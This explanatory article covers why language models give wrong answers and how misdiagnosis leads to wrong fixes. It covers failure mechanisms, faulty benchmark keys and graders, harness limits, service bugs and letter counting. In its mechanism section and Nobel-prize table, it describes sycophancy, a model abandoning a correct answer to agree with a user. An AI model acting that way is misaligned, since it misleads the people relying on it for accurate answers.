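# Misdiagnosing why language models fail, and the wrong fixes that follow

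## One word for many kinds of error

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all of them sometimes give false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones. These errors are commonly called "hallucinations", a term that describes how the answer looks but not what caused it. The model may have lacked the fact. It may have had the fact but failed to produce it, or produced it for one user but not for another who seemed to prefer a different answer. These faults have different remedies, and an engineer who mistakes one for another can put a lot of work into a fix that had no chance of succeeding, such as connecting a search engine to a model that already had the fact.

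### How a model produces an answer

A program called a tokenizer first splits the question into tokens, chunks of text that are often several letters long. Each token reaches the model as a number. The model then puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Any facts the model has are in its parameters. Together they make "Paris" a very likely continuation of "The capital of France is", though there is no table in which one could look up the capital. The intermediate results that pass from layer to layer are the model's activations.

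The model's last layer produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many recent models also generate text for their own use, which developers call thinking, before the answer that the user sees.

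The parameters get their values in training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as the standard starting point for building language systems. None of that text is labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model has only patterns to learn from. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or closing brackets, which follow patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn.

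In a second stage, developers train the model further, largely on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and treats users as the developers wish. This stage also affects how readily the model admits it doesn't know something and how readily it agrees with the user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word prediction and accuracy-based grading together reward guessing.

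### Six failure mechanisms

A failure mechanism is the process, inside the model or around it, that produced a wrong answer. Tokenization limits come first, because text is split into chunks before the model processes it. A model asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" may receive the word as two or three chunks, so its count depends on what it learned in training about how those chunks are spelled.

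Missing knowledge means that the fact is not in the parameters. Brunello (2026), in the survey chapter *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives a company's private records and events later than the training data as two standard cases. In a recall failure, the fact is in the parameters, but the model does not produce it in response to a particular question. For example, it may name the right author of a novel but give the wrong one when the question is reworded. People make similar errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite an old finding from psychology that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

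A language model confabulates when it has no usable fact and confidently invents an answer. OpenAI gives an example involving one of its own researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai. A widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles when asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and three wrong dates when asked for his birthday.

Sycophancy is changing an answer to match what the user seems to believe or want. A model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user replies that it is surely Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. A reasoning slip is an error in choosing or carrying out the steps from known facts to an answer. In one of Brunello's examples, the question contains every fact the model needs. Nick has 10 apples, sells 4, eats half of the rest and buys 2 more. The model correctly works out that 3 remain after Nick eats, but then writes that he has 6 and gets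 8 instead of 5.

Missing knowledge and confabulation are different, but they are easy to confuse because they so often occur together. Missing knowledge means that a fact is absent from the model's parameters. This leads to a false sentence only if the model confabulates, writing something in place of the missing fact. It could instead write "I don't know", which is called abstention.

Models with similar gaps in knowledge can give wrong answers at very different rates. In OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. By that measure, their gaps are about the same size. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%.

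So a model needs information to close a gap in its knowledge, and it needs to learn to abstain so that it doesn't fill the gap with an invented answer. A model that has learned to abstain still cannot tell anyone Kalai's birthday, and a model with a search tool may still invent one when the search finds nothing.

### The same wrong answer from different causes

Suppose someone asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023 and the model answers "Haruki Murakami". The winner was Jon Fosse. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example for another purpose, but it is useful here because many different causes could produce the same wrong answer.

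| Mechanism | How it could lead to "Murakami" | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge, then confabulation | The training data end before the announcement. The model has no winner for 2023 and produces a famous novelist of about the right kind. | The announcement itself, in the prompt; without it, "I don't know" |
| Recall failure | Asked what Fosse won in 2023, the model gets it right. Under the present wording, years of press speculation about Murakami outweigh the fact. | Another wording, or thinking before the answer |
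| Sycophancy | The model names Fosse when the question is neutral. This user had added that Murakami surely won at last. | Training or instructions that weaken the pull of the user's opinion |
| Reasoning slip | In its thinking the model starts from true premises (Murakami was often a favourite and had never won) and concludes that 2023 was the year. | A check on the steps |

Tokenization matters little here, because answering the question doesn't depend on the letters in a word. It would matter if the user had asked how many letters the winner's surname has.

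An accuracy score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. "Murakami" is wrong, so it scores zero in every row of the table. An honest "I don't know" also scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish it from these errors. A developer who sees accuracy of 60% therefore knows that the model answered 40% of the questions incorrectly or not at all, but can't tell from the score which remedy to use.

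In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about standard tests of factual accuracy. They distinguish missing knowledge ("empty shelves") from failures to recall stored knowledge ("lost keys"), and report that many errors others had attributed to missing knowledge were recall failures. In their data, the leading models had stored nearly all the facts. If that holds generally, a wrong answer often does not mean that the model lacks the fact.

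### Looking past the answer: probes and steering

Some of the evidence about causes comes from two techniques that look inside the model. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They run the model on many questions, record the activations for each as a list of numbers *h*, and label each one, for example by whether the answer was right. Then they fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for one label and low for the other. If the score also sorts new questions correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information to answer.

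Activation steering is an intervention in which researchers change a model's activations while it runs and observe the effect on its output. They typically add a multiple of some direction *v*, so that an activation *h* becomes *h + αv*. The direction may come, for instance, from the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted language model errors into two kinds and used steering to check the classification. They gave trivia questions to three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. If a model consistently failed under direct prompts, they classed the fact as absent. If it consistently answered correctly under direct prompts but failed under a different prompt with the same meaning, they classed the error as one made despite knowledge. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only with the second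 kind. It reduced those errors by up to 22%, compared with less than 8% where the fact was absent.

The difference supports the classification, but the effect is modest, and the models were much smaller than the current leading ones. Even at best, steering failed to correct more than three quarters of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer. When steering fails to correct an answer, that therefore doesn't prove the model lacks the fact.

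### How the word widened

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" in a positive sense, for adding plausible detail to a blurred image. Its use for errors began in machine translation, where researchers applied it to fluent translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the source document does not support. By that standard, even a true statement in a summary is a hallucination if the document does not support it.

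Researchers then split the category in two. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Brunello gives the example of a text stating that apples can be green, yellow or red. "Apples can only be blue" is an intrinsic hallucination, and "All apples are delicious" is an extrinsic one.

Chatbots usually answer without a source document, so their answers came to be compared with the world at large instead. The word "hallucination" then spread to nearly everything a model can get wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), applies it to a wrong capital for Saudi Arabia, an invented first traveller to Mars, a reply that ignores a request to translate, and the statement that 5+5×5 is 50. Software agents act on web pages and files as well as writing text, and the label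 now covers their actions too, such as trying to click a button that is not on the page.

The older senses of "hallucination" are still in use, and the same output can be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries may well call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering may not, because it is true.

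### What researchers mean by it

Kim and colleagues measured the disorder. They collected the 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title that appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and recorded how each defined the word:

| Definition of hallucination | Share of the 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
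| Output unfaithful to a given source | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating the model's uncertainty, and that figure includes papers that acknowledge the difference without acting on it. The difference matters because a detector that relies on signs of doubt will do well on hesitant answers but may miss confident errors, which are more dangerous to readers.

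They also found that 15% of the 91 papers concluded that the errors they studied called for external knowledge. Most of these (11% of the 91) had never tested whether the errors disappeared when the question was reworded, so they recommended a fix for missing knowledge without ruling out recall failure.

Those percentages cover only the 31 papers that passed two earlier filters. The result is starker in the full list in the appendix, where 41 of the 48 papers under "needs knowledge" have no test of rewording. That count somewhat overstates the case for the complaint, because many of the 41 present benchmarks or annotated datasets, where nobody would expect such a test, and "not tested" also includes papers to which the question does not apply. The sample is also skewed, since researchers who already distinguish between mechanisms may prefer a more exact word in their titles, as Calderon and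 colleagues did.

Kim and colleagues also questioned 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them any hypothesis. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. They could also pick any number of dimensions that matter most for sorting hallucinations. Nineteen picked whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, more than picked any other dimension. The group of volunteers is small, but the gap between 23 and four is hard to attribute to chance. People in the field seem to accept the distinction but leave it out of their experiments.

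The paper proposes a narrow definition that covers only confident errors, and it divides these by whether any rewording or change of settings brings out the right answer. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from the sense defined earlier, which is the act of inventing. They apply it to an error when the model is wrong and expresses no doubt under every wording they try. This is a pattern of behaviour over many prompts, and it can include facts that the model holds but that no tested wording brings out. Their "semantic illusion", an error that some rewording corrects, is close to recall failure.

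### The case for a single definition

Liu and colleagues respond to the same confusion in the opposite way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, their paper listed for 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, argues that the rival definitions share one structure and differ in what they leave unstated. Each presupposes a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true; a view *V*, the part of *W* that the model can see; and a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. For an input *x* and any claim *c* in the model's output, a truth function *T*(*x*, *c*), which depends on *W* and *P*, returns true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if the function returns false for at least one claim.

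In the Nobel example, *W* is the official record of the prizes, *V* is empty because the model is given no documents, and under *P* the record overrides whatever is in the parameters. The disagreement in the Holmes example ends once the tester specifies whether the passage or the real world takes precedence.

This scheme is useful because a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until one knows which world the developers checked the outputs against. A model can become more faithful to documents while getting worse on facts, which looks like a contradiction if a single undefined label covers both. Under the scheme, retrieval, which fetches documents and puts them in the prompt, helps with factual questions because it enlarges *V*. Liu and colleagues therefore expect it to help little where *W* is the state of a running program. In a fully specified world such as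 a chess position, a computer can label every claim as true or false without human judges.

They also respond to those who think hallucination is fundamentally misplaced confidence. An agent's picture of a web page might lack the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its chance of being right, it will say that it is unsure how to proceed. It avoids a false statement, but the form is still not submitted. Although this example is part of an argument for a single definition, it again separates a gap in the agent's information from a false statement that fills the gap.

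The definition cannot explain why a claim came out false, and Liu and colleagues do not suggest that it can. They say that explaining errors by their mechanism is valuable for diagnosis, and they describe their own aim as complementary. The two approaches are compatible so far, because a tester needs to know what counts as wrong before asking how it came about.

They want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in the model's internal picture of the world. That would exclude planning errors, where the picture is right but the action is poor, and incentive errors, where training has made the model sound confident despite doubt. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output. If a model says "Murakami" to please a user, the claim is false by the official record and counts as a hallucination, even though the model's internal picture may be correct. To apply the exclusion,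 one would first have to check whether the same model names Fosse when nobody has suggested Murakami.

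## First rule out faults in the test and the service

When a test marks an answer wrong, the model may not have made an error. The answer key, which lists the answers the test accepts, may be wrong. The grader, usually a program, may reject a right answer because of how the model wrote it. The software around the model may fail to supply something the model needs, or the company that runs the model may have introduced a bug. Remedies for the six failure mechanisms don't help in these cases, and most of these faults are easier to check for than anything inside the model.

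### Wrong answer keys

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked fifteen older benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers had begun to drop because leading models already scored so well on them. They gave samples of the questions to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that made no sense. One question in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, says that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you have, but the answer key gives 2. A question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mentions ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

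On SVAMP the models made 18.8 errors on average before the clean-up and 4.3 after it, so faults in the test caused 77% of the errors. The share was 48% on GSM8K but only 5% on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, so a tester cannot assume that the figure for one mathematics test applies to another.

The clean-up also exposed real failures. A 2024 version of Claude correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737 buses, and then rounded up to 738. Anyone who had assumed the last few per cent of errors were due to bad labels would have missed this.

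Newer and harder tests have the same problem, and their design can make it worse. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, accepted a question only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who vetted the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer in full.

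The 29% is a share of the questions, not of a model's errors. The share of errors caused by faulty questions depends on how good the model is. If 5 questions in 100 have a wrong answer key, they account for at most a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 50%, but they could account for every error of a model that scores 95%. An audit from two years ago may therefore understate the share of a current model's errors that comes from faults in the test.

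Faults in a test or its grading can account for almost all of the apparent failures of models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed apparent model failures on six tests. They called a failure a benchmark error if the question or answer key was wrong, a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct answer, and a model error only if neither was true. On the three tests that draw on public exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 cases were benchmark or grader errors. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. With the same grader, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

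These corrected scores are probably a little too high. On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could find marks it had unfairly lost but not marks it had unfairly gained. But this bias cannot explain the 148 cases.

Other 2026 audits report lower but widely varying rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from Arabic tests. The rate was 0.6% for a test of cultural knowledge and 18.2% for a medical one. For about half of the removed items, at least two of three judges blamed the answer key. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that errors affect about 37% of the items in BIRD and 27% in Spider, two tests of turning plain-language questions into database queries. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) documents that developers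 often build benchmarks from earlier ones and copy their wrong labels, so a newer test does not necessarily have fewer errors.

A tester can check an answer key as Vendrow and colleagues did, by giving the failed questions to several strong models. If the models agree with each other but not with the key, the key is suspect. If they all disagree with each other, the question may be ambiguous. Someone who knows the subject should then answer the suspect questions without seeing the key. A sample of the questions marked right is worth checking the same way, because the screening misses any faulty question on which every model matches the key.

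Relying on another model to confirm that a label is wrong is risky. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which a label marks the better one. One judge model confirmed 191 wrong labels in the test portion. The count fell to 118 when at least two of three judge models had to agree, and to 38 when all three did.

### Graders that reject right answers

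One problem in PHYBench, another of the six physics tests, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight *P*. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The answer key gives √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity with the top and bottom multiplied by √6. But PHYBench's grader compares how the expressions are written, and it gave the model's answer a score of zero.

Faults like these can change a score greatly. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues gave it 56 of those problems with the wording unchanged, but used a different grader and their own reference answers, since they didn't have the official ones. The model scored 82.6%. They conclude that most of the gap came from the evaluation rather than the questions. The two scores cover different sets of problems, so the gap is approximate.

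Tests where a model answers questions about images in a few words have a similar problem. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that on one of these, ST-VQA, between 28% and 48% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable, depending on the model. On ChartQA-Machine, a test about charts, the figure was at most 4%. The paper warns that developers who review a model's errors on a test like ST-VQA to decide what to fix next may spend much of their time on answers that needed no fixing.

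Checking a grader is easy if the tester has kept the model's full answers. The tester can rewrite some answers from the key in another correct form and see whether the grader still accepts them. They can also run a second grader that compares meaning, or uses algebra software for formulas, and read every answer on which the two graders disagree.

### What fifteen faulty marks do to a comparison

Suppose two models take a test of 500 questions. Model A gets 400 right and model B gets 410, so B leads by 82% to 80%. An audit of A's 100 marked errors finds that 15 are faults in the answer key or the grader, which raises A's score to 415, or 83%. Whether A is ahead of B depends on how B answered the same 15 questions.

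| What happened on the 15 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 400 (80%) | 410 (82%) |
| The key was wrong, and both models gave the true answer | 415 (83%) | 425 (85%) |
| The grader rejected A's notation but accepted B's | 415 (83%) | 410 (82%) |
| The key was wrong; A gave the true answer and B gave the key's | 415 (83%) | 395 (79%) |

If both models lost the same marks, correcting the grading raises both scores and their order stays the same. This is roughly what happened with the image questions, where the correction changed the order of the four models on only two tests, each time by swapping two adjacent models.

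A grader that marks a model's answers wrong because of their notation can change how models rank. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 26.5%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (39.5%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5%). After the corrections it came first with 90.2%, ahead of Gemini (89.9%) and Claude (87.6%). These scores are too close for the order to mean much, and the audit had picked its questions from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, which favours that model.

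*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) lists three database questions that fit the last row of the table. After the correction, a system called CHESS went from wrong to right on all three, while another, SFT CodeS-15B, went from right to wrong. A model can match a wrong key by chance or because the test was in its training data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* treats unusually frequent agreement with wrong labels as a possible sign that the model was trained on the test.

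To compare two models, the tester therefore has to apply the corrected key and grader to all the answers from both, not just audit one model's errors. Otherwise, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. *SALUS* finds that errors in BIRD make it impossible to rank two systems whose scores are within about five percentage points of each other. Even with a perfect key, a lead of ten questions in 500 could easily be due to chance.

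Only 85 of A's errors are worth sorting by mechanism. An engineer who attributes the other 15 to missing knowledge and adds a search tool will see no improvement on them, and may wrongly conclude that the search tool is bad.

### The setup around the model

A test can have a correct answer key and a sound grader and still lack something the model needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs models in two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the provider adapter, uses features built by the model's developer to keep the model's private thinking from one move to the next and to condense a long history.

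OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, on a run that used the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

OpenAI had already looked into such a gap with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the standard software at the time deleted all the model's private thinking after each move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the thinking and used a summary instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games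 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, but ARC Prize's own runs support it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for GPT-6.2's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

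GPT-6.2 Astra has the same parameters in both setups, so when it fails a game in the standard setup but solves it with the adapter, the failure doesn't show that it can't work out the rules. It does show that the model is weak at working from its own notes, which would matter to anyone whose product also discards the model's thinking. The Decoder reported in July that ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies. That is a reasonable aim, but a score from a shared setup doesn't measure the best each model can do.

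A high score with the adapter does not mean that the software solved the games, although the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests that it did ("harness" is the usual word for the software around a model). GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The later model needed the memory, but it also made far better use of it.

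The choice of setup can change which model looks better. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, Fable scored 97.72% but is behind Astra.

A tester should read exactly what the model received when it failed and check whether the software had cut anything. If something is missing, the tester should restore it, change nothing else, and run the question again. The tester should check limits on the length of the answer in the same way. Such limits are part of the dispute over Apple's puzzle study, which is covered under reasoning errors.

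### A disputed setup: chatbots and voting information

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on questions that American voters might ask before the midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

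Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for developers, NPR reported in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (November 2026). Developers who use this interface do not automatically get everything that the company adds to its own app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes one of the safeguards, which directs people to accurate voting information. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web version.

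If that is right, the developer interface can't explain most of Claude's errors. But "comparable" is vague, and with a one-in-three error rate, the two versions could still differ enough to matter to voters. Testers could settle the question by asking both versions the same questions on the same day, recording whether the model searched the web, and publishing both error rates. Until then, the nonprofit has the stronger argument, because Anthropic has only said what may have happened.

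The nonprofit also found that 32% of the voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. A refusal comes from the model, and the fix would be to change how readily it abstains. An error message may come from the service, in which case changing the model would not help. The combined figures do not show how much of the difference between the languages comes from the model and how much from the service.

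### Faults in the service

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens of text. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. Then a routine change in how the company distributed requests across its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get a run of poor answers while another noticed nothing.

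The second bug came from a wrong setting on some servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers, and code contained syntax errors.

The third fault was harder to recognise. Before picking each token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return the wrong candidates, which could leave out the most probable token. An earlier workaround hid the fault until Anthropic removed that workaround in August.

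In the Nobel example, the dropped token might be the start of "Fosse". The model would then continue with something less probable, perhaps "Murakami", which would look exactly like a recall failure. The usual test for a recall failure would seem to confirm it, because the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. A tester who reworded the question and got "Fosse" would credit the new wording.

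Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025), so a stray token may not spoil the final answer. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a 500-question test would contain about four misrouted answers, and some of those would still be right. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints seem to contradict each other, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since begun running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

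In spring 2026, users made similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three product changes and reports that the underlying model was unaffected. One change lowered the default reasoning effort to make replies faster. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon found the tool less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April.

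Another of the changes resembles the ARC-AGI-3 problem. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's older thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, in the words of the postmortem quoted by Willison (2026). A user could easily have mistaken this for a limit of the model.

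An outside tester who can't inspect a company's servers can still compare results across dates and providers. It helps to keep a small set of questions the model has reliably answered, and to run each one many times whenever quality seems to fall. If the model starts failing questions it used to get right, and its version has not changed, the service and the settings are the first things to check. Running the same set through another company's cloud can narrow down the cause. In 2025 the second and third bugs did not affect Claude on outside platforms such as Amazon's, so the same model would have done better there than on Anthropic's own service.

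## Letters and lists: when tokenization is to blame and when it is not

Large language models became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is tokenization. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. The model receives "berry" as a number, which carries no information about the two r's in it.

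The model has to learn such spellings many times over in training, because a capital letter, a leading space or a bracket changes how the tokenizer splits "strawberry". The variants listed by Rabe and colleagues use 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 separate entries in GPT-4's vocabulary.

A model that has learned a word's spelling can still miscount its letters, so it helps to distinguish three faults. A reading limit means the model cannot access the letters inside a token. A counting error is a small reasoning slip in which the model has the letters but adds them up wrongly. An output error occurs when the activations contain the right count but the model produces a different number.

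Tokenization explains only why models have trouble reading the letters inside a token. If it caused all their counting errors, those errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. They should disappear when every letter has its own token, and a model that always reads single letters should never make them. Models should also have no trouble counting the words in a list, where letters don't matter.

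### Separate letters and written steps

The strongest early evidence for the tokenization explanation comes from Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, random strings of a's and b's and asked it to count one of the letters, with 1,000 strings per condition. They could not change the tokenizer, but they could change its output by formatting the strings differently. The tokenizer merges an unbroken string such as "abbab" into chunks of two to four letters. If every letter stands in quotation marks, with commas in between, each gets its own token. They also asked either for the number alone or for a step-by-step count. These were the accuracies for counting a's:

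| Length of string | Format | Number alone | Step-by-step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | Unbroken | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| 10–20 letters | Each letter in quotes | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters | Unbroken | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 30–40 letters | Each letter in quotes | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model counted step by step, separating the letters of a short string raised accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8%. That is hard to explain unless tokenization had made individual letters difficult to identify. But on long strings, separating the letters barely helped when the model had to give the number immediately, so something besides reading the letters limited its accuracy.

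Zhang and colleagues attribute this to model design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so they can do only a limited number of operations in a row before producing a token. If a model writes down a running total, it can read that total and continue from there. But the total helps little if the model cannot tell which letters the next chunk contains.

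Models that read bytes provide further support. Computers store text in bytes, and an English letter takes up one. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained small models from scratch and tested them on CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters. After further training on these tasks alone, the byte-level version of their larger model scored 97.5%, compared with 46.4% for the version with ordinary tokens.

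They also point out that ordinary language models do such tasks almost perfectly in Amharic after a few examples, although the models saw hardly any Amharic in training. Their tokenizers typically have no ready-made chunks for Amharic script and fall back on bytes, so the models may do well because the tokenizers don't merge the letters.

### Counting and locating letters in ordinary words

Random strings of a's and b's are hard for a model because it cannot have learned their spelling. The evidence that tokenization causes failures is much weaker for ordinary words, whose spelling the model may have learned.

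Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, made several open models read each letter of an English word as its own token. Counting did not noticeably improve, so they rejected tokenization as the cause. Their result does not justify that conclusion, because words rarely appear in this form in training data, and the unfamiliar format may have hurt counting as much as the separate letters helped. The experiment with a's and b's also suggests that separating letters helps mainly when the model writes out its steps.

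Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, have better evidence against the tokenization explanation. They asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. Even the best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words, although every prompt gave the correct counts for "strawberry" as an example. Most models seldom listed letters that were not in the word. They mainly made mistakes with repeated letters, which they usually undercounted. If tokenization hides letters, two r's in one token should be harder to count than two r's in different tokens, but the error rates were about the same.

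How much tokenization matters seems to depend on the task. For *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large collection of text and turned them into questions whose answers a program can check. For example, what is the position of the first "e" in "cheese"? Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had to reply with only a number. Uzan and Pinter then correlated accuracy with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no linear relation, and a negative value means that accuracy tends to fall as the property grows.

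| Task | Average accuracy | Correlation with number of tokens in the word | Correlation with length of the letter's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | −0.05 | – |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | −0.14 | – |
| Locate a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Locate a letter's last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.04 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens hardly mattered for counting a given letter. The true count mattered more, with a correlation of −0.31, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding about repeated letters.

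The length of the token containing a letter did matter for locating that letter. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, it was the strongest factor, with a correlation with accuracy of about −0.25 on both tasks. It was not the strongest factor for the average model. Longer words tend to have longer tokens, but word length correlated less strongly with GPT-4o's accuracy, so it can't account for the whole effect. Still, a correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation.

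Tokenization probably affects locating a letter more than counting it, because locating requires more knowledge about the tokens. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model needs to know how many r's each token has, for example that "berry" has two. To locate the last r, it also needs to know the order of the letters in "berry" and how many letters come before "berry".

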